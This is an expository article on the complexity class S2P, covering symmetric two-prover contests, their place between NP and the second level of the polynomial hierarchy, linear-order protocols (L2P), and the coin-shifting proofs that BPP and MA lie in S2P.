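# Symmetric alternation (S2P) and one-round contests between two provers

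## Problems, proofs and the contest between two provers

S2P is a class of yes/no problems in computational complexity theory, the field that sorts problems by how much time, memory or outside help a computer needs to solve them. For S2P, the help comes from two competing provers, one arguing that the answer is yes and the other that it is no. Each writes one message without seeing the other's, and an efficient procedure reads both and picks a winner. A problem belongs to S2P if the prover who is right can always write a message that wins, whatever the other sends. Ran Canetti and, independently, Alexander Russell and Ravi Sundaram introduced the class in the mid-1990s. Russell and Sundaram called the idea symmetric alternation.

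### Questions, certificates and oracles

A decision problem is a yes/no question about an input string of bits, such as "Is this number prime?" Inputs with the answer yes are the problem's yes-instances, and the rest are its no-instances. Papers in the field usually refer to a problem by its set of yes-instances, called a "language". An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of n bits, it takes at most about n^k steps for some fixed k. P is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Complexity theorists call polynomial-time algorithms efficient, even though some take n^100 steps, and this definition is convenient because an efficient algorithm can call another and remain efficient.

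The standard hard example is SAT. Its input is a Boolean formula, built from true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some assignment of truth values makes the formula true. For example, (a or b) and (not-a or b) and (a or not-b) is a yes-instance, because setting both variables to true satisfies it. Adding a fourth clause, (not-a or not-b), turns it into a no-instance, because each of the four possible assignments then makes exactly one clause false. Checking every assignment is practical for two variables, but n variables have 2^n assignments, and no method is known to avoid exponential time on every formula.

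A satisfying assignment for a formula may be hard to find, but it is easy to check by plugging it in. NP is the class of problems whose yes-instances can be checked efficiently in this way. Each NP problem has a polynomial-time verifier, and an input is a yes-instance exactly when some certificate, a message of length at most polynomial in the input's length, makes the verifier accept. Cook's theorem gives an efficient translation of any NP question into an instance of SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, so SAT can represent all of NP. coNP is the class of problems whose no-instances have such certificates. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is a coNP problem, and the obvious evidence for a yes answer is a list of all 2^n failing assignments to its n variables, which is far too long to send.

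Whether P equals NP is still open. Most researchers believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, as Maier (2026) recounts in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. An algebraic version of the problem was settled on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that the classes VP and VNP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this result as a traditional warm-up for P versus NP. If P equalled NP, nearly all the classes in this section would equal P, so when complexity theorists say that one of them is larger than another, they are usually stating a belief.

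An oracle is an imagined subroutine that answers any question of some fixed kind in one step. A superscript denotes an oracle, so P^NP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle for NP questions, such as whether a given formula is satisfiable. P^NP contains both NP and coNP, because the algorithm can ask one question and return either the answer or its opposite.

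### The second level, and randomness

Some questions seem to need more than one certificate. One example is whether a given circuit of logic gates can be replaced by a smaller circuit that computes the same function. The smaller circuit would be a certificate for yes, but the verifier would still have to confirm that it agrees with the original on every one of exponentially many inputs. Problems of the form "there is a y such that for all z, a quick check succeeds" make up the class Σ2P. Problems of the form "for all y there is a z such that a quick check succeeds" make up the class Π2P. The complement of the circuit question is in Π2P because it asks whether every smaller circuit differs from the original on some input.

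Σ2P and Π2P are the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP are the first, and each further level adds one more switch between "there is" and "for all". Most researchers believe that every level adds new problems; if two neighbouring levels were equal, the hierarchy would "collapse" to the lower one. The whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Such an algorithm can try all possible messages one by one, reusing the same memory.

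A second family of classes uses randomness. A problem is in BPP if some polynomial-time algorithm that tosses coins answers it wrongly with probability at most 1/3 on every input. The choice of 1/3 is arbitrary, because running the algorithm many times and taking the majority answer makes the error tiny. A problem is in ZPP if some polynomial-time algorithm that tosses coins never answers it wrongly but may give no answer, with probability at most 1/2, in which case it can be run again. ZPP^NP is the class of problems that such an algorithm can solve with an NP oracle.

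### Small circuits and promises

An algorithm has to handle inputs of every length with one fixed program, while a family of circuits can have a separate design for each length. A problem has small circuits, or is in P/poly, if it can be solved by circuits whose size grows only polynomially with the input length. Some problems that no algorithm can solve have small circuits. *Randomized Computation and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, gives an example in which all computer programs are numbered and an input of length n is a yes-instance if program n eventually halts on a string of n ones. All inputs of length n then have the same answer, so a circuit that ignores its input and outputs that one bit is always right. These circuits exist, but no algorithm can compute which bit each one should output.

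The other notion we need is the promise problem. An ordinary decision problem classifies every input as yes or no, while a promise problem specifies a set of yes-instances and a separate set of no-instances, and an algorithm may do anything on other inputs. For example, given a circuit that is promised to output 1 on either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3 of its inputs, decide which. Trying a few hundred random inputs almost certainly gives the right answer for any circuit that keeps the promise. If a circuit outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs, sampling gives an arbitrary answer, and nobody knows an efficient way to detect such circuits.

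When a promise problem serves as an oracle, an algorithm may query an input that breaks the promise. Under what Hirsch and Volkovich (2025) call loose access in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle*, the oracle may give any answer to such a query, and may answer differently if the algorithm repeats it, but the algorithm's output must still be correct. Inconsistent answers cause no additional difficulty for deterministic polynomial-time algorithms, because such an algorithm can record each answer in a table and look it up instead of repeating the query.

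### One exchange before a verifier

Now let two all-powerful provers face a polynomial-time verifier. The yes-prover argues that the input x is a yes-instance and sends a certificate y. The no-prover argues the opposite and sends a certificate z. The verifier computes a predicate P(x,y,z), a function with the value 1 or 0 (its letter has nothing to do with the class P), and decides for the yes-prover if the value is 1 and for the no-prover if it is 0. In the form that Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*, gave the definition, a problem is in S2P if there is such a predicate, computable in polynomial time, with two properties:

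- if x is a yes-instance, there is a y such that for every z, P(x,y,z) = 1;
- if x is a no-instance, there is a z such that for every y, P(x,y,z) = 0.

Both certificates have polynomial length. In the terminology of Cai's *S₂^p ⊆ ZPP^NP* (2001), y beats z when P(x,y,z) = 1, and z beats y when P(x,y,z) = 0. A certificate is irrefutable if it beats everything the other prover could send. The definition requires that the prover whose claim is true always have an irrefutable certificate. *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, compares this to a judge who receives written arguments from two lawyers, neither of whom can read the other's.

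Every NP problem is in S2P. For SAT, the yes-prover sends an assignment, and the verifier checks whether it satisfies the formula, ignoring the no-prover. A satisfying assignment wins whatever the no-prover sends, and if the formula has none, the no-prover wins with any message. Swapping the provers' roles shows that every coNP problem is in S2P too.

It helps to draw the contest as a table. Fix an input x. Give each possible yes-certificate a column and each possible no-certificate a row, and write P(x,y,z) in the cell where column y meets row z. Here is a small table for a yes-instance:

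| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| z2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Column y3 contains only 1s, so y3 is irrefutable. The other three columns each contain a 0, so the yes-prover can lose by choosing badly even though the answer is yes. For instance, y1 loses to z1 and z3. On a no-instance, the table must have a row of 0s.

No table can have both a column of 1s and a row of 0s. If column y3 is all 1s, for example, then row z2 has a 1 where it crosses that column, so it cannot be all 0s. The same is true of any column and row in a table of any size, so the two provers can never both hold irrefutable certificates.

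A table can easily have neither, though:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every column of this table has a 0 and every row has a 1. A prover who saw the other's message before replying could always win, but when both send their messages simultaneously, neither can be sure of winning. The definition of S2P excludes such tables for every input x, so whoever designs a protocol has to prove that none occurs. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, defines Promise-S2P (prS2P) by the same two conditions but imposes them only on inputs that satisfy the promise. Other inputs may have any table.

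Real tables are enormous. Certificates of 100 bits already give about 10^30 columns and as many rows. The verifier can compute any single cell quickly, but it cannot read through a column to see whether a certificate is irrefutable, and it does not have to. It looks at the one cell that the two provers have chosen between them. (Some writers, the 2002 blog post among them, swap the axes and look for a row of 1s or a column of 0s.)

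Canetti's own definition differs slightly in that neither prover has a fixed side, and each must be able to force the correct answer. Cai sketches why this gives the same class. Each certificate gets an extra first bit stating the answer it defends. If the two bits agree, the verifier gives that answer. Otherwise it runs the original contest, with the certificate marked 1 as y and the one marked 0 as z. Either prover can then force the correct answer by sending 1 followed by the irrefutable yes-certificate on a yes-instance, or 0 followed by the irrefutable no-certificate on a no-instance.

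### Inside both halves of the second level

The crossing argument also locates S2P in the hierarchy. If x is a yes-instance, then by definition there is a y such that for all z, P(x,y,z) = 1. If x is a no-instance, the table has a row of 0s, so it has no column of 1s, and no such y exists. Hence

x is a yes-instance ⟺ ∃y ∀z P(x,y,z) = 1,

with ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for all". That is exactly the shape of a Σ2P question. Now start from the rows. A no-instance has a row of 0s and a yes-instance does not, and to deny that some row is all 0s is to assert that every row contains a 1:

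x is a yes-instance ⟺ ∀z ∃y P(x,y,z) = 1.

This is the Π2P shape, so S2P lies in Σ2P and in Π2P.

The first line describes a contest in which the yes-prover commits to a message before the no-prover replies. In the second, the no-prover commits first. For a problem in S2P, the order does not affect who wins. Cai characterises S2P as the problems in Σ2P ∩ Π2P for which the same predicate demonstrates both memberships. A problem can also be in the intersection through two unrelated predicates, one for each class, and then nothing guarantees a fair simultaneous contest.

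Nobody can prove that requiring a single predicate is a real restriction without also proving that P differs from NP, because the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P if the two were equal. Researchers have instead looked for evidence by building an artificial oracle, giving every machine access to it, and showing that the two classes then differ. This means that no argument that still works when oracles are added can prove the classes equal. Russell and Sundaram did this only for machines that use the oracle monotonically, meaning that adding strings to the oracle can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Harry Buhrman and Lance Fortnow later removed the monotonicity condition, in work that the 2002 blog post announced.

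### A tighter home for BPP

S2P came out of the study of randomness. In 1983 Michael Sipser and Clemens Lautemann showed that BPP lies in Σ2P ∩ Π2P. *Yet Another Proof that BPP ⊆ PH* (Volkovich, 2026) gives a simplified proof of this result. Canetti (1996), in *More on BPP and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, and Russell and Sundaram each looked for a smaller class that would still contain BPP, and both found that S2P does. Russell and Sundaram considered the intersection unnatural and took the naturalness of S2P as a sign that it is strictly smaller than the intersection.

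Russell and Sundaram also gave as a motive an earlier question from Uriel Feige, about interactive proofs in which the competing provers cannot fully see each other's strategies. They studied the non-interactive version as a first step, and reported that the interactive version still had no exact characterisation.

*Another proof that BPP ⊆ PH (and more)* (Goldreich and Zuckerman, 1997) includes a diagram of the known containments among classes between P and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. S2P and ZPP^NP had the same known neighbours above and below, so a single node marked X stands for either class, and Goldreich and Zuckerman wrote that they did not know how the two were related. Four years later, Cai proved that S2P lies inside ZPP^NP. Under standard derandomization assumptions, which most complexity theorists believe, both classes equal P^NP (Computational Complexity, *Complexity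 Class of the Week*, 2026).

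## Designing a one-exchange protocol and checking that it works

To place a problem in S2P, a designer chooses what each prover sends and the polynomial-time rule the verifier uses to pick a winner from the two certificates. The designer must then prove that the yes-prover has an irrefutable certificate on every yes-instance and that the no-prover has one on every no-instance.

Nothing else needs proof, because the two provers can never both hold irrefutable certificates. The verdict may be wrong when both provers send bad certificates, because the definition puts no condition on that case.

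The proofs usually describe an honest certificate, let the opponent send an arbitrary string, and show that the honest certificate wins. The opponent's string may be malformed, so the verifier needs a rule for that case. In the main protocol in Russell and Sundaram, the verifier rejects if the yes-prover's message is malformed, and otherwise accepts if the no-prover's message is malformed. The no-prover therefore wins if both are malformed. The opposite choice would also work, because an honest prover never sends a malformed message.

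### Comparing two records of a computation

In the protocols for NP and coNP problems, the verifier ignores one of the provers, so the second adds nothing. A second prover becomes useful when neither a yes nor a no answer has a short certificate that one prover could send alone.

Given a Boolean formula with its variables in a fixed order, one satisfying assignment is larger than another if it has "true" at the first variable where they differ. The problem is to decide whether the largest satisfying assignment sets the last variable to true. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the answer is no. A satisfying assignment whose last variable is true does not prove that the answer is yes, because a larger one may set that variable to false.

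An algorithm with an NP oracle can settle the question by fixing the variables one at a time. It asks the oracle whether some satisfying assignment sets the first variable to true, and fixes that variable to true if the answer is yes and to false otherwise. It then does the same for each remaining variable, keeping the earlier ones fixed. The answer to the last query is the answer to the question, which is therefore in P^NP.

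For any problem in P^NP, each prover can send a record of the whole computation, with an answer to every query and a satisfying assignment for each formula answered "yes". The verifier runs the algorithm on the two records side by side until their answers to a query differ. If they never differ, both records give the same output, and the verifier adopts it. Otherwise, the prover who answered "yes" to that query wins if and only if the attached assignment satisfies the formula.

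Consider the formula φ = (not-a or not-b) and (b or not-c). If a is true, the first clause forces b to be false, and then the second forces c to be false. The largest satisfying assignment, written as bits for a, b and c, is therefore 100, and the correct answer is no. The no-prover's honest record is "yes (100), no, no". The yes-prover needs a record that ends in "yes", and can tell the first lie at any of the three queries:

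| Yes-prover's record | First difference | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|---|
| no; yes (011); yes (011) | Query 1: does a satisfying assignment have a true? | The no-prover said "yes", and 100 satisfies φ |
| yes (100); yes (110); yes (111) | Query 2: does one have a and b true? | The yes-prover said "yes", but 110 violates (not-a or not-b) |
| yes (100); no; yes (101) | Query 3: does one have a true, b false and c true? | The yes-prover said "yes", but 101 violates (b or not-c) |

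The no-prover wins each time. The record in the top row contains only one lie. After the yes-prover falsely denies that a can be true, the algorithm queries assignments in which a is false, and 011 does satisfy φ. A verifier that counted valid assignments would pick the wrong winner, giving this record two points and the honest record one. The verifier avoids this by stopping at the first difference, because both computations have made the same queries up to that point.

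For the general proof, suppose one prover sends the honest record, in which every answer is correct and every "yes" has a satisfying assignment, and the other sends anything in the right format. If all the answers agree, the common output is correct. If they first differ at query i, both records answer the same i-th query, because the algorithm is deterministic and the earlier answers were identical. If the honest answer is "yes", its assignment passes the check and the honest prover wins. If the honest answer is "no", the queried formula is unsatisfiable, so no assignment the opponent attached can pass, and the honest prover wins again. The argument does not depend on which side the honest prover is on, so it proves both statements.

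A "no" answer needs no evidence, because a prover who gives a false "no" loses to an opponent who sends a satisfying assignment for the same query. The certificates have polynomial length, since a polynomial-time algorithm can make only polynomially many queries, each of polynomial length. Russell and Sundaram's records also contain the machine's state at every step, which the verifier checks for consistency. The answers and assignments alone would be enough, because the verifier can recompute the states by rerunning the algorithm.

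### Building new protocols from old ones

Swapping the provers' roles and reversing the verdict turns a protocol for a problem into one for its complement, which is the same problem with the yes and no answers switched. The new predicate is P′(x,y,z) = 1 − P(x,z,y), and an irrefutable certificate for either side of the old contest is irrefutable for the other side of the new one. S2P is therefore closed under complement, meaning that it contains the complement of each of its problems. Nobody knows whether NP is closed under complement.

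Comparing records also works with stronger oracles. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm queries a problem A in S2P. Each correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has an irrefutable certificate in A's own contest, and the honest prover attaches one to every answer. At the first answer where the records differ, the verifier runs A's contest on that query with the two provers' certificates, and the honest prover wins because its certificate is irrefutable. Russell and Sundaram used this argument to prove that P^S2P, the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve with S2P oracles, equals S2P. Since NP lies in S2P, they obtained as a corollary that S2P contains P^NP. Closure under "and" and "or" also follows, since an algorithm can make two S2P queries and combine the answers.

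The proof fails if the oracle is a promise problem in prS2P. The algorithm may then make a query that breaks the promise, for which neither answer has an irrefutable certificate. The output must be correct whichever answer the oracle gives, so the honest prover may choose either. But a dishonest prover can choose the opposite answer, attach a certificate that happens to beat the honest one, and lie about every later query. The verifier stops at the first difference, so it never checks the later answers. Hirsch and Volkovich list as open whether every language decided by a polynomial-time algorithm with a prS2P oracle is in S2P.

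### Naming an element of a linear order

The question about the last variable also has a much simpler protocol, in which each prover sends an assignment and the larger satisfying one wins. This contest is special because the verifier can compare any two assignments, including two that the same prover might have sent.

*Strong vs. Weak Range Avoidance and the Linear Ordering Principle* (Korten and Pitassi, 2024) defined the class L2P from contests like this. In a strict linear order, no element precedes itself, one of any two different elements precedes the other, and if u precedes v and v precedes w, then u precedes w. A problem is in L2P if each input x has such an order ≺ₓ on strings of some fixed polynomial length, where a polynomial-time procedure can compare any two strings and the first string begins with 1 if x is a yes-instance and with 0 if it is a no-instance.

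In the corresponding contest, the yes-prover names a string that begins with 1, the no-prover names one that begins with 0, and the smaller string wins. Every finite linear order has exactly one smallest element. If it begins with 1, the yes-prover can name it and beat any string the no-prover names, and if it begins with 0, the no-prover can win the same way. Both statements in the definition of S2P follow, so L2P lies in S2P. The designer then has to prove that the relation is a linear order for every input and that its smallest element begins with 1 on yes-instances and 0 on no-instances.

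The order for the formula φ lists the satisfying assignments from largest to smallest (100, 011, 010, 000), then the violating assignments in any fixed order. Putting an answer bit of 0 or 1 in front of each assignment makes two strings, and the one with the correct bit comes first. The correct bit is the value of the last variable if the assignment satisfies φ, and 0 otherwise. The order therefore begins 0100, 1100, 1011, 0011. The yes-prover's best string is 1100, which loses to 0100.

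SAT has an order of this kind. Let 1w denote an assignment w with a 1 in front. The strings 1w for which w satisfies the formula come first, in alphabetical order, then all strings that begin with 0, and finally the strings 1w for which w does not satisfy it. The smallest string begins with 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so NP lies in L2P.

L2P is also closed under polynomial-time reductions, but the proof requires more than the one for S2P because the new contest must again be a linear order. Hirsch and Volkovich (2026), in *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, construct such an order directly from an algorithm that queries a problem A in L2P. Its elements are tuples c = (c₁, c₂, …), with one string for each query the algorithm could make. Given a tuple, they run the algorithm and answer the j-th query with the first bit of cⱼ. They compare two different tuples at the first position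 j where they differ, using A's order for the j-th query. That query is the same in both computations because the tuples agree on all earlier positions.

The main thing to check is that if c precedes c′ and c′ precedes c″, then c precedes c″. Suppose c and c′ first differ at position j, and c′ and c″ first differ at position k. If j < k, then c″ agrees with c′ through position j, so c precedes c″ there. If k < j, then c agrees with c′ through position k, so c precedes c″ there. If j = k, the order for a single query compares all three tuples at that position, and that order is transitive. The smallest tuple has, at each query, the smallest string in A's order for that query, so all its answers are correct, and so is the output of its computation. Hirsch and Volkovich then put the output bit in front of the tuple, just as the answer bit stands in front of an assignment in the order for φ.

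It follows that P^NP lies in L2P, as Korten and Pitassi had shown. They left open whether L2P equals S2P. Hirsch and Volkovich later proved that a Karp–Lipton collapse also holds for L2P.

### Provers without fixed sides

Canetti's definition, in which neither prover has a fixed side and each must be able to force the correct answer, gives the same class.

Any predicate that satisfies this definition also satisfies Russell and Sundaram's. On a yes-instance, the required message is the one with which the first prover can force the output 1, and on a no-instance, it is the one with which the second prover can force 0.

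For the converse, Cai puts the extra answer bit in front of each certificate, which extends P to a predicate P̂. Let u be an irrefutable yes-certificate for P on some yes-instance. If either prover sends 1u, the verifier outputs 1 whatever the other prover sends. If the other message begins with 1, the verifier outputs 1 at once. If it begins with 0, the verifier runs the original contest with u on the yes-side and outputs 1 because u is irrefutable. On a no-instance with an irrefutable no-certificate v, either prover can make the verifier output 0 by sending 0v, for the same reason.

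A small case makes the construction visible. Suppose that certificates for P are single bits, that the yes-certificate 0 beats both no-certificates, and that the yes-certificate 1 beats only the no-certificate 1. The table for P̂ is then as follows, with the first prover choosing the column and the second the row:

| | 10 | 11 | 00 | 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
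| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The message 10 has a column of 1s when the first prover sends it and a row of 1s when the second does. The table is also symmetric about its diagonal, so the verifier does not need to know who sent which message.

Canetti's form is useful when the answer is a string of bits. *Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time* (2026) adopts it for decision problems and extends it to functions by letting the verifier output a string. Each prover must have a message that makes the verifier output the correct string, whatever the other prover sends.

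### When a design fails

Most failed designs turn a valid two-step exchange into a simultaneous one. Consider the question "Is there a bit a that differs from every bit b?" The answer is no, because whatever a is, b can equal it. In the obvious protocol, the yes-prover sends a, the no-prover sends b, and the yes-prover wins if the two differ. If the no-prover moves second, it copies a and wins every time. If both move at once, the table is:

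| | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b = 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the game of matching pennies. The input is a no-instance, so the table should have a row of 0s, but each row contains a 1 because the yes-prover can win by sending the opposite of the no-prover's bit. This design fails, but the question is still trivially in S2P, since a verifier that ignores both messages and always decides for the no-prover is a valid protocol.

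The same mistake is easier to miss in the problem of deciding whether a circuit C can be replaced by a smaller one that computes the same function. Suppose the yes-prover sends a smaller circuit D, the no-prover sends an input w, and the yes-prover wins if C and D agree on w. On a yes-instance, the yes-prover can send an equivalent circuit and win against every w. On a no-instance, every smaller circuit disagrees with C on some input, but that input may differ from circuit to circuit. The no-prover must choose w before seeing D, so it may have no w that always wins. If every no-instance had a list of polynomially many inputs such that each smaller circuit disagreed with C on at least one of them, the no-prover could send that list, and the problem would be in S2P. Nobody has shown that such a list always exists.

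Sometimes either prover could safely go first, and a simultaneous exchange still seems impossible. Korten and Pitassi study functions f that map the 2^n − 1 nonzero strings of n bits to strings of n bits. If f never maps two inputs to the same output, it misses exactly one string, and the question is whether some chosen bit of the missing string is 1. A prover who moves first can name the missing string, and an opponent who moves second can expose a false claim by sending an input that f maps to the named string. When both move at once, a liar names a string that f does hit, but the honest prover would need to send the input that hits it before knowing which string the liar will name. (If f does map two inputs to the same output, the question is about the first such pair instead, which keeps the answer unique.)

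Korten and Pitassi proved that this difficulty is real in the decision-tree model, in which an algorithm can learn about f only by looking up its values. In this model, even randomized algorithms with an NP oracle cannot find the missing string or a repeated output. One-exchange protocols cannot either, because Cai's theorem puts S2P inside ZPP^NP. So in this model, Σ2P ∩ Π2P contains problems that have no one-exchange protocol. A protocol that exploits the internal structure of the circuit for f might still exist.

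### Why S2P seems to have no complete problem

No algorithm can decide from a verifier's code whether its protocol is valid and so defines an S2P problem. For any program M that runs without input, we can build a verifier that, on an input of length n, simulates M for n steps. If M has not halted by then, the verifier decides for the yes-prover. If M has halted, the verifier plays matching pennies with the first bits of the two certificates. This verifier always runs in polynomial time, and its protocol is valid exactly when M never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every M. A designer therefore has to prove validity separately for each protocol.

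NP does not have this difficulty, because any polynomial-time procedure that reads an input and a certificate defines an NP problem, whose yes-instances are the inputs for which some certificate passes. This makes it easy to construct a complete problem for NP, meaning a problem in NP to which every other NP problem reduces. One such problem is to decide, given the code of a verifier, an input and a time limit, whether some certificate makes the verifier accept in time. We can reduce any NP problem to it by supplying that problem's own verifier.

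The same construction fails for S2P. It would ask, given a verifier's code, an input and a time limit, whether the yes-prover has an irrefutable certificate. If the code can be anything, this question has the form "there is a y such that for all z" and captures all of Σ2P, which is probably larger than S2P. Restricting it to inputs whose tables have a column of 1s or a row of 0s gives a promise problem that is complete for prS2P. The more natural problem of estimating the value of a succinct zero-sum game is also complete for prS2P, but neither is known to be an ordinary decision problem in S2P. Russell and Sundaram noted in their first paper that S2P is a promise class in this sense, like BPP. Korten and Pitassi conclude that it seems to have no complete problem.

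Korten and Pitassi avoided the promise for L2P by using a search problem called the Linear Ordering Principle. The solver receives a circuit that is supposed to define a linear order on n-bit strings, and must find either the smallest string or a violation of the rules for a linear order. A violation is an element that precedes itself, a pair of different elements neither of which precedes the other, or a triple u, v, w in which u precedes v and v precedes w but u does not precede w. Evaluating the circuit a few times confirms any of these. Every circuit has a solution, whether or not it defines a linear order, so the problem needs no promise. They proved that L2P consists of exactly the decision problems that reduce to this search problem in polynomial time.

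A one-exchange protocol solves the Linear Ordering Principle too. Each prover sends either an element or a claimed violation. A genuine violation beats any element and any false claim, and the alphabetically first of two genuine violations wins. If neither prover sends a genuine violation, an element beats a false claim, and the smaller of two elements wins. The verifier outputs the winning message. Either prover can force the correct output by sending the alphabetically first violation if the circuit has one and the smallest element if it does not.

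An S2P table can also break its rule by having neither a column of 1s nor a row of 0s. Proving this means showing a 0 in every column and a 1 in every row, and there is no obvious short proof when the table has exponentially many rows and columns. A prover who noticed that a table was invalid would therefore usually be unable to convince the verifier.

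## Letting the verifier toss coins

The verifiers in the previous section are deterministic, but many efficient algorithms toss coins. A BPP algorithm is in effect a verifier that ignores both provers and relies on random bits, so a protocol for BPP with a deterministic verifier has to get those bits from the provers. One prover cannot choose them alone, because a dishonest prover would pick one of the rare coin sequences on which the algorithm errs.

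### Combining strings from both provers

Suppose the algorithm uses m coins, so a coin sequence is a string of m bits. A sequence is accepting if the algorithm answers yes on those coins. The bitwise sum σ ⊕ τ of two strings has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. In the simplest attempt, the yes-prover sends σ, the no-prover sends τ, and the verifier runs the algorithm on σ ⊕ τ. Neither prover can control the sum without knowing the other's string.

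This still fails. Here is the table for a yes-instance of an algorithm with two coins that errs only on the sequence 11, with yes-strings as columns and no-strings as rows:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every column contains a 0, so no single string is irrefutable. But the 0s lie in different rows, so a yes-prover who could send both 00 and 01 would have an accepting sum against every no-string.

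So both provers send lists of strings. A yes-string σ hits a no-string τ if σ ⊕ τ is accepting, and the yes-prover wins if its strings together hit every string on the no-prover's list. In the small example, the yes-prover sends two different strings and the no-prover sends three. On a no-instance with one accepting sequence out of four, each yes-string hits exactly one of the four possible strings, so the two yes-strings miss at least one of the no-prover's three.

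When m is large, the no-prover needs a short list that works against every yes-list, because outnumbering the hits could take too many strings. With 100 coins, a list of yes-strings might hit nearly half of the 2^100 possible no-strings. A probabilistic argument shows that such a short list exists.

### The argument with 100 coins

Suppose an algorithm uses 100 coins and errs with probability below 1/200 on every input. The yes-prover sends 100 strings and the no-prover sends 10,001. Both halves of the proof use the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

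On a yes-instance, draw the 100 yes-strings at random and fix any no-string τ. Each sum σ ⊕ τ is then a uniformly random sequence, so it fails to be accepting with probability below 1/200. All 100 yes-strings miss τ with probability below (1/200)^100. There are 2^100 possible strings τ, so the probability that the list misses any of them is below

2^100 × (1/200)^100 = 10^−200.

Some list therefore hits every string that the no-prover could send, which makes it irrefutable.

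On a no-instance, fix any list of 100 yes-strings and draw τ at random. Each yes-string hits τ with probability below 1/200, so at least one of them does with probability below 100/200 = 1/2. If the no-prover draws 10,001 strings independently, the yes-list hits all of them with probability below 2^−10,001. There are 2^10,000 possible yes-lists, and the probability that any of them hits the whole no-list is below

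2^10,000 × 2^−10,001 = 1/2.

So there is a single no-list that contains an unhit string whatever list the yes-prover sends. The no-prover's list is longer because it has to work against all 2^10,000 possible yes-lists, while the yes-prover's list only has to hit 2^100 strings.

For m coins, the same calculation works with an error below 1/(2m), m yes-strings and m² + 1 no-strings, all of polynomial length. These counts are convenient but far from minimal. With 100 coins and error below 1/200, 14 yes-strings and 365 no-strings also satisfy the same two bounds.

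The argument proves only that good lists exist, but an honest prover can find one by drawing it at random. The yes-prover's random list fails with probability below 10^−200, and a no-prover who sends 10,100 random strings instead of 10,001 fails with probability below 2^−100.

### An error rate too high for the lists

The easiest mistake is to start the argument with an algorithm that errs too often. Suppose the algorithm wrongly accepts some no-instance whenever its first six coins are all 0. Its error there is only 1/64, but the yes-prover can build an irrefutable certificate for the false claim from 64 strings, one beginning with each six-bit pattern. Whatever τ the no-prover sends, one of these strings agrees with it in the first six places, so their sum begins with six 0s and the algorithm accepts.

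If each yes-string hits at most a fraction ε of the no-strings, then k yes-strings together hit at most a fraction kε, so an error ε below 1/k guarantees that some no-string is left unhit. For example, with 100 yes-strings and an error below 1/200, more than half of all no-strings are left unhit.

Repeating the algorithm lowers the error but uses more coins, so the yes-prover needs more strings. Suppose an algorithm errs with probability 1/3 on 100 coins. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables, the majority vote of t runs errs with probability at most e^(−t/18). After 96 runs this is about 1/207, which would be small enough for 100 coins, but the algorithm now uses 9,600. The yes-prover would need over 1,200 strings to hit everything on a yes-instance, far too many for an error of 1/207. With 200 runs there are 20,000 coins, the threshold 1/(2m)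 is 1/40,000, and the error is at most about 1/67,000. The error falls exponentially with the number of runs, while the threshold falls only in inverse proportion to it, so with enough runs the error always drops below the threshold.

### Checking a proof with coins

MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is the randomized counterpart of NP. A prover sends a proof and the verifier checks it using random coins. On a yes-instance, some proof passes with high probability, and on a no-instance every proof fails with high probability. MA contains NP, and it also contains BPP because the verifier can ignore the proof.

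The shifting argument extends to MA with little change. The yes-prover sends a proof w along with its 100 strings, and the verifier uses the sums as coins for checking w. Suppose again that the check uses 100 coins and errs with probability below 1/200. On a yes-instance, the yes-prover sends a valid proof and the first calculation still applies. On a no-instance, the no-prover's list must also work against every possible proof. If w has 1,000 bits, there are 2^11,000 possible messages from the yes-prover instead of 2^10,000, so the no-prover sends 11,001 strings, which is one more than before for each bit of the proof.

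This rule also explains the original 10,001. The yes-prover's 100 strings are a kind of 10,000-bit proof that a verifier could check by drawing τ at random. A good list always passes, and on a no-instance any list fails with probability above 1/2. The no-prover supplies enough values of τ that every false proof of that length fails on at least one of them.

If the verifier always accepts a valid proof, no shifts are necessary. Goldreich and Zuckerman give a short protocol in which one prover sends the proof and the other sends a single coin sequence. Suppose a check uses 100 coins and accepts a false proof with probability below 1/200. In 131 independent runs, it accepts a given false proof every time with probability below (1/200)^131, which is less than 2^−1,001. By a union bound over all 1,000-bit proofs, some sequence of 13,100 bits makes the check reject every false proof in at least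 one run. In the protocol with shifts, the no-prover's 11,001 strings take about 1.1 million bits.

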